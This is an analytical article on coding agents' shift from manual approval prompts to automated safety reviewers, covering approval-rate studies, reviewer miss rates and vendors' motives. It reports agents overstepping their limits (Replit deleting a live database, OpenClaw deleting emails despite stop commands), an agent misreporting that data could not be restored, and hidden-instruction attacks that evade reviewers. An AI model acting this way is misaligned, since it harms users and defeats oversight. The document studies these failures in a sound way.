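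On a literal reading of Claude Code's documentation, a developer who has chosen Manual could still get auto mode if a project's settings file specifies it. A project's settings file normally overrides the developer's personal one. Claude Code ignores auto mode in a project file, presumably so that downloaded code can't loosen the agent's permissions. But the documentation states that it then skips the developer's personal setting and uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode.

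Claude Code handles unattended runs differently. Developers often start these from a script, for example to check new code overnight, when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Since version 2.1.302, these runs start in Manual mode unless the script specifies another mode. Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed it in advance or set up another program to answer approval requests. This change tightened the default, because some runs, including those through outside cloud providers, could previously start in auto mode.

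Anthropic also loosened another rule for unattended use. Under the March design, an unattended run in auto mode ended once it reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was no person to ask. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. This avoids wasting a night's work over one refused command, but it also gives a persistent agent more chances to find an action the classifier will allow.

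### OpenAI, Cursor and Google

OpenAI loosened Codex's default mainly by relying on a sandbox. When it released the command-line version in April 2025, the agent could read files by default but had to ask before editing them or running commands. A later preset for version-controlled projects runs the agent in a sandbox, where an ordinary bug fix may produce few approval requests even without automated review.

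When Michael and Roesner tested Codex in May and June 2026, automated review was off by default, and users could turn it on or off at any time. It applied to every tool in a session, so a user could not, for instance, have the reviewer handle shell commands while personally approving emails. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer around the start of August, according to Anthropic, but that does not necessarily mean the default changed.

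ChatGPT's agent mode gives users much less choice. When OpenAI launched it in July 2025, the company said the agent would ask before consequential actions such as purchases. OpenAI and its model therefore determine when the agent asks. In tests by Michael and Roesner, the agent's remote browser had no permission settings and opened Gmail without the permission that ChatGPT's chat mode required. Chat mode also refused to send an email whose text resembled a hidden instruction, even though the user had asked it to.

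Cursor took a similar approach to Codex. From October 2025, its agent on Mac computers ran most shell commands in a sandbox by default, with no internet access, instead of asking about each one. Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent released in June 2025, asked before editing files or running commands unless the user turned approvals off. Antigravity, the code editor Google launched that November, had new users choose during setup how much the agent should do without review. None of the three used a separate reviewing model by default at the end of 2025.

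### GitHub and Amazon add a reviewer

GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot on 26 October. When the agent needs permission to run a command, open a web address or use a file location, a language model evaluates the request. Requests that the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead, and the rest go to the user.

Users have to select this mode from a menu. An enterprise administrator can make it the default for new sessions, block it, or block the "Allow All" mode while keeping assisted permissions available. If company policy rules out the chosen default, the session starts with manual approval.

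When an action is doubtful, Copilot asks the user to decide, whereas Claude Code usually blocks it and lets the agent try something else. Copilot's approach keeps a person involved, but the agent can't run unattended for long if doubtful actions are common. Claude Code's auto mode interrupts developers less, but they may never review an action that the classifier wrongly allowed or blocked.

Amazon's version falls between the two. Giri and Raina (2026) announced it for paying users on 10 November in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*. As in Claude Code, the user's rules come first. A model then reviews the remaining actions, allows those it classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and asks the user when it can't decide. After three consecutive steps with a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user. In one of Amazon's examples, the model lets the agent add a line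 to a project's list of changes but stops it from disabling the project's automatic checks.

"Approve for me" is off by default, though Amazon promotes it. A pop-up about new features in Kiro's code editor includes a switch that turns it on for every new chat. Amazon charges automated review to the user's plan, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't charge most subscribers for it.

Amazon's internal figures suggest that such a mode can reduce prompts. In one week of Kiro's command-line use, the agent asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls. In a later week with "Approve for me", saved rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer handled the other 30%, passing about 2% of those to the user, or roughly 0.6% of all actions (0.30 × 0.02). The real share may be higher, because some saved rules may have required a prompt. The two weeks may also have involved different people and tasks.

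### New prompts and new ways around them

Some changes have made agents stop more often, even in products whose defaults became looser. Until early July 2026, Claude Code would by default eventually continue if nobody answered its question. It now waits unless the user has set a time limit. This matters most for questions about what the user wants, because no safety reviewer can answer them.

Anthropic also added a safeguard against deleting important folders, such as a user's home directory. In a terminal, auto mode now asks the user before running a command that would do this, instead of leaving the decision to the classifier. If nobody responds within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such commands immediately until the user sends another message, though the agent can still carry on with other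 work.

Bypass mode uses the same prompt, but since version 2.1.311 users have been able to turn the prompt off in this mode by setting the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` before starting the program. Anthropic tells them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they can do without.

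## How well do approval prompts catch harmful actions?

Users of coding agents refuse very few of the agents' requests for approval. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Amazon's figure for Kiro is almost identical. Giri and Raina report that users approved 97.1% of requests in the week when the agent asked before 15.8% of its tool calls. For every 1,000 tool calls that week, users therefore saw about 158 prompts and refused four or five.

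Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most requests are probably safe. If they are, even a very attentive user would approve nearly all of them. For example, if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who refuses every harmful request and nothing else approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a developer who never reads a prompt and so prevents no harm.

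Automated reviewers give a rough idea of how many requests deserve a refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, in which Codex's reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests to leave the sandbox. Kiro's reviewer blocked under 1% of the actions it checked. These models make mistakes too, but boredom can't explain their high approval rates. People's 3% refusal rate may exceed the share of requests that are dangerous, since users also refuse when the agent has picked the wrong file or misunderstood the task.

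To find out whether people notice danger, a researcher has to know which requests are harmful and count how many of those people refuse.

### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a clearly dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

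The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode alone caught 800, and people alone caught six. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), compared with about 15% of those it blocked (137 of 937). If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. With only six catches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Adding a human check to auto mode would have raised the total caught only slightly, from 937 commands (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

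Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would largely rule out that difference, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

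Fatigue during the session explains only part of the result, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may already have had a habit of clicking "yes".

### How far the result carries over

Anthropic designed the study and published it to justify making auto mode the default, so its choices deserve scrutiny. Testers lose nothing by approving a command that would wipe a practice database, so they have less reason to check it carefully than developers whose own databases are at risk. They may also know less about shell commands than working developers do, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers.

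Other features of the design should have helped the testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are subtle. We can't tell from the study whether these features helped more than the others hurt. But even if working developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch only 54%.

The published result also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Auto mode probably didn't reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately, since it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's March test, but Anthropic changed the system between the two tests.

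The study is also limited because it compared auto mode only with Claude Code's existing prompts. A command's text often does not reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which rebuilds a program but can also run whatever a project's own scripts contain. It finds that approvers who rely on the text block both dangerous commands and harmless ones that look the same. The 13.6% therefore measures how people performed with limited information. They might have done better with a prompt that showed which files a command would delete or where it would send data.

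### What developers say they do

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. 76.6% said they looked harder when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did when a request was unexpected. If the testers had behaved like this, they should have noticed a clearly dangerous command.

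The gap may arise partly because people overstate their diligence and partly because careful readers fail to recognise dangerous commands. In interviews from the same study, one practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. Several paid less attention because a sandbox limited what the agent could do, which is a sensible reason.

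In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

People who checked the agent's code carefully were hardly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that chance could explain. Wu and colleagues point out that the two tasks are quite different. A code reviewer can study a finished change and come back to it later, while someone answering a prompt has to predict, in the middle of other work, the effects of an action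 that has not happened yet. Some of those effects, such as a leaked password, never appear in the code.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes line by line, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who approve freely may run into more incidents, so this doesn't show that awareness makes anyone careless. But it casts doubt on whether warning users about the dangers would be enough to make them read approval prompts.

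Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other precautions, and found none. These developers tended to approve more without close review, and they did not make greater use of safeguards. The people who delegate the most may therefore give approval prompts the least attention.

The survey measures habits, and quick approval is not always a mistake. A developer who has seen the same test command a hundred times has little reason to study it again. The researchers did not ask about allow rules, which can let safe requests through without a prompt. They also discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly, and may have lost some honest answers.

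### When people catch more

In the simulated-day experiment mentioned earlier, from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant as it handled everyday email, travel and shopping tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

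Several differences could explain this. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. The session had only 18 prompts. Nearly four in ten actions overreached, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a Claude Code user may go days without seeing a harmful request. Yan did not vary these features one at a time, so we don't know how much each helped.

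The 59.6% may also understate how careful people were. Of the 34 participants who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, probably because they were glad to have it done. They blocked about 68% of the other actions (138 of 204). They spent an average of 142 seconds on all their decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, a developer who faced 150 prompts a day would spend about 20 minutes answering them.

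For another group of participants, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not visibly improve people's judgement, at least in so short a session. The same problem could affect Copilot and Kiro, whose reviewers pass doubtful actions to the user. Even if a reviewer referred every overreaching action, the user might still approve almost half of them.

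The remaining participants, who wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask", blocked overreaching actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than people who reviewed each action individually. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. In 24 of 56 cases, a participant approved an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

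Yan can't say why this group approved more, because its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. Yan also added people to the group later without random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who stopped the fewest actions. Nobody faced real consequences, and some may have wanted the $12 travel insurance that Yan counted as overreach.

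Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. A plan describes a whole piece of work before the agent starts, so a developer can compare it with what they wanted, while a single command gives them much less to judge. The difference suggests that people review larger units of work better.

But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because they spotted a danger. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Users who review plans probably catch mostly the same misunderstandings, and an agent can still run a harmful command while carrying out a plan that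 its user was right to approve. Measuring how well people spot danger in plans would require planting a dangerous step in one, as Anthropic did with commands.

### Automated review in real use

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live service's database.

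Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, however, and the safety systems may have flagged one mode more readily than the other. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, attempts that the reviewer had blocked still looked suspicious. Anthropic does not say how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

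The two groups of users may also have differed, because auto mode was optional at the time. Claude Code did not offer it on older models, so manual sessions may have involved weaker agents. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from actions that an allow rule let through without a prompt. The comparison involved real stakes, unlike the tester study, and it also favours auto mode, but we can't determine from it how much of the gap auto mode caused.

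Auto mode also makes serious mistakes. In Anthropic's March evaluation, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than its user authorised, for example by using a credential it found. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Auto mode also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the organisation. OpenAI's results for Codex are similar. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's reviewer stopped 90.3% of artificial overeager actions, but red-teamers still found ways to mislead it.

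In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had caught and refused them. Anthropic therefore called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That is good advice for developers who will read each request closely, but the tester study suggests that few do.

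Auto mode can do much worse when the user's wishes are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which Ji and colleagues gave an early version 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. It missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (20%). Some of the misses never reached the reviewing model, because Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions that did. Anthropic's 17% came from real sessions, while these scenarios were designed to be hard. Neither figure is comparable with the testers' results, which involved clearly dangerous commands. Outside adversarial testing commissioned by Anthropic found that auto mode stopped most attacks but not all.

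### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Most of these results describe single sessions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the damage also builds up over time and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine takes over routine work, its operators lose practice and lose track of what is going on, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong.

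By this argument, developers who delegate their coding to agents get less practice at judging code, and beginners may never learn to judge it. Agents also produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. These shortcuts usually work, which makes it harder to notice when they fail.

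Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Vendors can use people's reactions to an agent to improve it. If tired users approve quickly, and the vendor counts each approval as a success, training will favour whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent would then be harder to supervise, even though nobody intended that.

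One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that people using a search engine evaluate pages, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while the work is under way, and that people probably can't adjust as fast as agents change. This argument is only partly convincing, because people may adapt by supervising differently. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, which could reflect either fading vigilance or a better way of supervising.

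Mitchell and colleagues agree that clearer explanations and fuller logs would help, but they don't share others' expectation that these would solve the problem. They point out that a person needs judgement to use an explanation, and they expect heavy use of agents to weaken that judgement. A persuasive explanation can also increase trust in a wrong answer. Reviewers also need breaks and time to practise, which depend on the employer rather than the software.

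The most ambitious objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to supervise them. The paper replies that no one has demonstrated this yet, and that any system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes make mistakes. Training agents on people's preferences won't reliably prevent those mistakes if the people have stopped paying attention.

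The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports the claim that attention fades within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker. For that, the paper relies on self-reports, research on other kinds of automation and early findings such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether the same developers get worse at catching an agent's harmful actions over months or years.

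In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree, but the correlation is weak (0.22). It could mean that demanding supervision wears people down or that people who understand less find supervision harder.

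If the argument is right, it applies to automated review as much as to approval prompts. Auto mode spares developers tiring routine decisions, but it also means they get less practice and know less about what the agent has been doing. When Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, a developer who has not followed the work for hours may have to judge an action that the reviewing model would have blocked.

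## Do the new defaults follow revenue, user demand or safety?

Coding agents ask for approval less often than they did in 2025, and there are three plausible explanations. Vendors may want customers to use more tokens, users may want fewer interruptions, and automated review may prevent more harm than the prompts it replaces. All three could be true at once, so the best evidence comes from decisions for which the explanations predict different choices. Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026, when it changed Claude Code's default at different times on plans with different pricing.

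### What each explanation predicts

A vendor that follows revenue would loosen the default first on metered plans, where customers pay for the extra tokens. It would loosen the default last for flat-rate subscribers, especially while computing power is scarce. It would charge for the tokens the reviewing model uses like any others, and it would advertise the extra work without drawing attention to the extra cost.

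This explanation also has a long-run version, in which a vendor accepts losses on subscribers because some of them will later persuade their employers to sign metered contracts, a route that Anthropic describes in its securities filing. Such a vendor might well loosen the defaults on its flat-rate plans first and provide the reviews for free. This version is plausible but hard to test, because it fits almost anything that pleases users.

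If user demand determines the defaults, they should change first for the users who complain most about approval prompts, and soon after a rival offers a smoother product. The vendor would drop charges that put people off and make the old mode easy to restore. It would also give company administrators the controls they ask for, even those that reduce use.

A vendor that puts safety first would wait until tests showed that the reviewer catches more than users do, then switch every plan at about the same time. It would review actions for free so that nobody chose bypass mode to save money, and it would publish the reviewer's misses. It would try hardest to persuade people in bypass mode to switch, because they have the least protection, and would not press users who already review actions carefully by hand to do the same.

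### Flat-rate plans came first

Anthropic's changelog gives dates for several changes to Claude Code's defaults and charges in the weeks after the August announcement:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Plans | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Reviews become free | Pro, Max, Team | Flat-rate |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default | Pro, Max, Team | Flat-rate |
| 14 September | Tasks split among several agents use fewer of them by default | Pro | Flat-rate |
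| 19 September | Reviews no longer cost extra in most cases | Enterprise, API, cloud providers | Mostly metered |
| 22 September | Default model changes from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus | Pro, Team Standard | Flat-rate |
| 25 and 28 September | Auto mode becomes the default | Enterprise, API, cloud providers | Mostly metered |

The order in which the plans switched is evidence against the short-run revenue explanation. For six weeks, the new default applied mainly on plans where extra work cost Anthropic money, in a quarter when it was renting expensive short-term computing. The metered plans switched only days before the quarter ended, too late to add much to that quarter's revenue. But they switched in time to raise October's run-rate revenue, a measure that gives extra weight to metered use, and Anthropic filed to sell shares in October.

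The flat-rate plans are also not entirely flat, since Anthropic can sell usage credits to subscribers whose longer runs take them past their limits.

Anthropic said it delayed the change on metered plans to give administrators time to review it. That reason fits the demand explanation better than the safety explanation, because if auto mode is safer, the delay left company developers with the weaker protection for longer.

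The delay may also have had a technical cause. Anthropic had said it planned to stop charging metered customers for reviews, and it did so by having its servers check actions as part of the main model's requests. According to the changelog, it withdrew that method from three cloud providers on 15 September, restored it on 19 September and changed the default within the next nine days. If Anthropic was waiting to make reviews free before changing the default, we can infer little about its motive from the timing.

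Auto mode may become more valuable to Anthropic on Enterprise plans as companies with older types of seat renew. At renewal they move to the current plan, on which Anthropic bills separately for every token, so a longer run by one of their developers will add to the bill.

Anthropic evidently does not choose every default to minimise the cost of serving its subscribers, since two other defaults in the table affect that cost in opposite ways. Using fewer agents per task on the $20 Pro plan saves Anthropic money, as the revenue explanation predicts, though it also stops one large task from using up a small allowance. Moving Pro users to Opus costs Anthropic more, because Opus 5.5, released the same day as that change, costs twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, which followed six days later.

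Anthropic's decision to tighten the default for unattended runs to Manual mode is harder to explain by short-run revenue. A script that runs overnight can use many tokens, and many of the affected customers pay by the token, so Anthropic was not maximising use. It may have wanted scripts to behave predictably, or it may have considered unattended work riskier.

### Free reviews and longer runs

Dropping the charge for reviews fits all three explanations. Like OpenAI's free reviews, it removes a reason to choose bypass mode. It also makes auto mode more attractive. Tech2, a technology news site, wrote that Anthropic probably needed to drop the charge to get people to use auto mode.

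Anthropic can also recover the cost of free reviews on a metered plan. Suppose a developer pays $100 a month for work that costs Anthropic $15 to serve, in line with its average, and reviews add 5%, or 75 cents, to that cost. Anthropic recovers the 75 cents if auto mode leads the developer to buy about 90 cents' worth of extra work.

Anthropic openly promoted that extra work. In its August announcement, it wrote that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models such as Opus 5 running for hours. It also reported that, among Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, the people using it shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes).

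Customers want more finished work, which usually takes more tokens, so the claimed 25% increase in pull requests fits both user demand and revenue but has no bearing on safety. It is also weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the mode was optional and the most productive developers may have chosen it first. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, token use could have risen by more or less than 25%, depending on how much work went into each pull request.

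Amazon had similar evidence but made a different choice, leaving Kiro's automated review off by default and charging users for it. Kiro's users approved requests about as often as Claude Code's, and Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of sessions started with all approvals turned off. The charge gives people who dislike prompts a small financial reason to turn off approvals altogether, which costs nothing extra but protects them less.

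Approval fatigue alone therefore does not determine the default. Amazon may be at an earlier stage, since its staff had used the feature for only two weeks when it launched. Anthropic also began with an optional mode whose reviews used tokens. Amazon's reviewer runs on an Anthropic model, so Amazon may also want to recover what it pays for each check.

### Whom Anthropic tried to persuade

Anthropic asked users who had set either bypass mode or manual approval a one-time question about switching to auto mode. For bypass users, the switch adds protection but may slow the agent down, so it makes sense for safety but brings in little extra revenue.

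Manual approval was already the default before August, so users who had written it into a settings file had probably chosen it deliberately. They were more likely than most to read the approval prompts, and in March Anthropic had conceded that auto mode might be a step backwards for careful reviewers. A vendor concerned only with safety could have left them alone. But asking them once is much milder than the repeated marketing that banks used to sell overdraft coverage.

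A more revealing change came on 23 September, when Claude Code's `/insights` command began to recommend auto mode, according to the changelog. The command reports on a user's recent sessions, and it now estimates how many permission prompts auto mode could have handled. That estimate would mean little to users in bypass mode, who see hardly any prompts. The recommendation appeals mainly to people who still approve actions themselves, and it offers them convenience rather than protection. The demand and revenue explanations predict such a recommendation, but the safety explanation does not.

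### What customers were told

In its August announcement, Anthropic gave its test results, explained how to return to manual approval and said that it would notify Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The September extension was one line among dozens in the changelog.

Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, calls this a quiet change that may have loosened teams' safety without anyone signing off on it. Calling it quiet is partly unfair, since Anthropic had announced its plan seven weeks in advance. But Ganglani still presented it as news eight weeks after the change, which suggests that many users had missed it. Whether the change loosened a team's safety depends on how carefully the team was reading its prompts. His point about signing off holds either way, because a company may want to decide for itself whether a model can approve actions on its systems.

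Anthropic told customers more about the cost of reviews than about the cost of longer runs. Claude Code warns metered customers if their reviews become billable, and in VS Code it also prompts them to confirm that they want to continue. The August announcement mentions the reviewer's "small number of extra tokens" but does not estimate how many more tokens a developer uses when the agent stops asking for approval. Those tokens could easily cost a metered customer more than the reviews do. A vendor that sets defaults to raise revenue would have a reason to omit the estimate, but so would any company that treats usage figures as commercially sensitive.

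### Competition and user requests

Many users want fewer prompts. Giri and Raina quote two requests from Kiro's public issue tracker, including one from a user who was "really tired of approving every single request". An Amazon employee who tried the new mode reported that checking out a project went from 15 approval requests to none, and that the feature closed "a major feature gap". Amazon chose these quotations to promote the feature, and more than a fifth of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues preferred to be asked every time. But the complaints match users' behavior, since many turn approvals off when they have no better option.

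A developer who finds one agent's approval requests tiresome can try another the same afternoon, so a vendor that keeps asking for approval risks losing customers to one that doesn't. This makes demand and revenue hard to separate, because the vendor earns money by giving users what they want. Competition might also lead a vendor to loosen its default even if it would prefer the whole industry to be more cautious.

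Vendors can compete on safety too. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hidden instructions, and published the comparison in its August announcement. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with automated review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which could change the result.

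This test supports choosing Claude Code over Codex, but it provides little evidence on whether auto mode should replace manual approval, because it did not include manual approval. Most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves, not the reviewer. Even in bypass mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

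### Administrators pull both ways

Company administrators are the customers best placed to resist a looser default. They are responsible for security and the budget, and they can change a setting for hundreds of developers at once. Between September and early November, according to the changelog, Anthropic let them cap how much effort models put into a task and block particular models. Those who run Claude Code through their own gateway also got shared monthly budgets for groups of developers and a report of each person's past spending.

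These controls limit what Anthropic can earn from longer runs. They fit the demand explanation best, though a vendor motivated by revenue might offer them too, because large companies may refuse to sign a metered contract without them.

Some administrators want more automation. According to Anthropic, Garner Health, a US healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees so that it no longer had to maintain lists of permitted commands by hand. Gusto adopted the mode because its engineers were bypassing approvals entirely in response to the prompts. Manual approval gives an administrator little control if every developer applies it differently, whereas auto mode starts everyone with the same rules. Anthropic chose both companies as examples, so we can't infer from them how many others objected.

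In March, administrators had to approve auto mode before anyone could use it. Now they have to opt out to block it, so Anthropic's default applies if an administrator misses the notice.

### Two public failures

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was testing it. He had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, make restoring a project easier and add a mode for planning without changing code.

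The other case involved OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave it access to her email on 23 February 2026. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the conversation to fit the model's memory. It began deleting messages and kept going when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

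OpenClaw's developers soon made the agent recognise more stop commands, such as "please stop". That makes a runaway agent easier to halt but does not prevent an instruction from being lost.

In both cases, the user relied on a plain-language instruction that the software did not enforce. A compulsory approval prompt before each deletion might have prevented the damage, if the user had read it. Replit instead mainly limited the damage its agent could do. Separating the databases protects users without making the agent stop more often, so a vendor can do it for safety, convenience or revenue.

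Public failures therefore push vendors to prevent rare disasters, but not necessarily to keep approval prompts for routine work. Nor have these failures stopped the move away from manual approval. Anthropic introduced auto mode a month after Yue lost her emails.

More capable models alone are unlikely to stop agents from exceeding their authority. SmarterArticles also describes a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who tested four recent models on tasks that gave them a chance to do so. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the setups that completed more tasks were no better at staying within bounds. The researchers chose situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. But a vendor that wants to justify a looser default on safety grounds still needs more than a better model. It also needs evidence about its reviewer or its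 sandbox.

### The vendors' case and the critics' case

Anthropic argues that manual approval requires developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Many respond by approving everything or turning the prompts off. On this view, the realistic alternative to automated review is careless approval or no approval step. Amazon similarly argues that a prompt is valuable only when the person is making a real decision.

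Two Anthropic employees told Willison, an independent software developer, that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. Anthropic would suffer if the mode leaked its code or destroyed its experiments, so its use of the mode is good evidence that it believes the mode is safe enough. It is weaker evidence about safety at other companies, whose systems Anthropic's engineers did not set up and whose staff did not write the reviewer's rules.

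Even critics such as Willison agree that constant approvals do not keep people safe. But Willison notes that the reviewer missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's main test, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attack. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second tool before running the tests. The request looks like ordinary preparation, but the tool could steal data if it is malicious. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

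Mitchell and colleagues object to how vendors frame the choice. They argue that companies expect users to supervise agents but give them almost none of the tools needed to do it well, and that developers judge agents mostly by speed, accuracy and throughput. By this argument, the poor results of Anthropic's testers are a reason to design better approval prompts, which Anthropic did not test, rather than evidence that people should stop approving actions.

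Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, raises a concern about consent. He had switched to auto mode himself before August and accepted responsibility for the result, but he writes that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. This objection would still have some force if auto mode caught every dangerous command, because it concerns who made the decision.

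Anthropic has the better argument about typical users, who rarely refuse anything when prompted, but it has not shown that replacing the prompts was better than improving them. Short-run revenue does not explain the order of events well. User demand explains most of how Anthropic presented the change, and safety testing probably influenced when it felt able to make the change. Anthropic may also have hoped to win larger contracts later, which would fit all of this.

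In their announcements, neither Anthropic nor Amazon gives revenue as a reason for its default. A company is unlikely to advertise such a reason, so the omission proves little. The argument that revenue decided either default is inferred from pricing and timing, not from any internal document or statement.

### What data would settle it?

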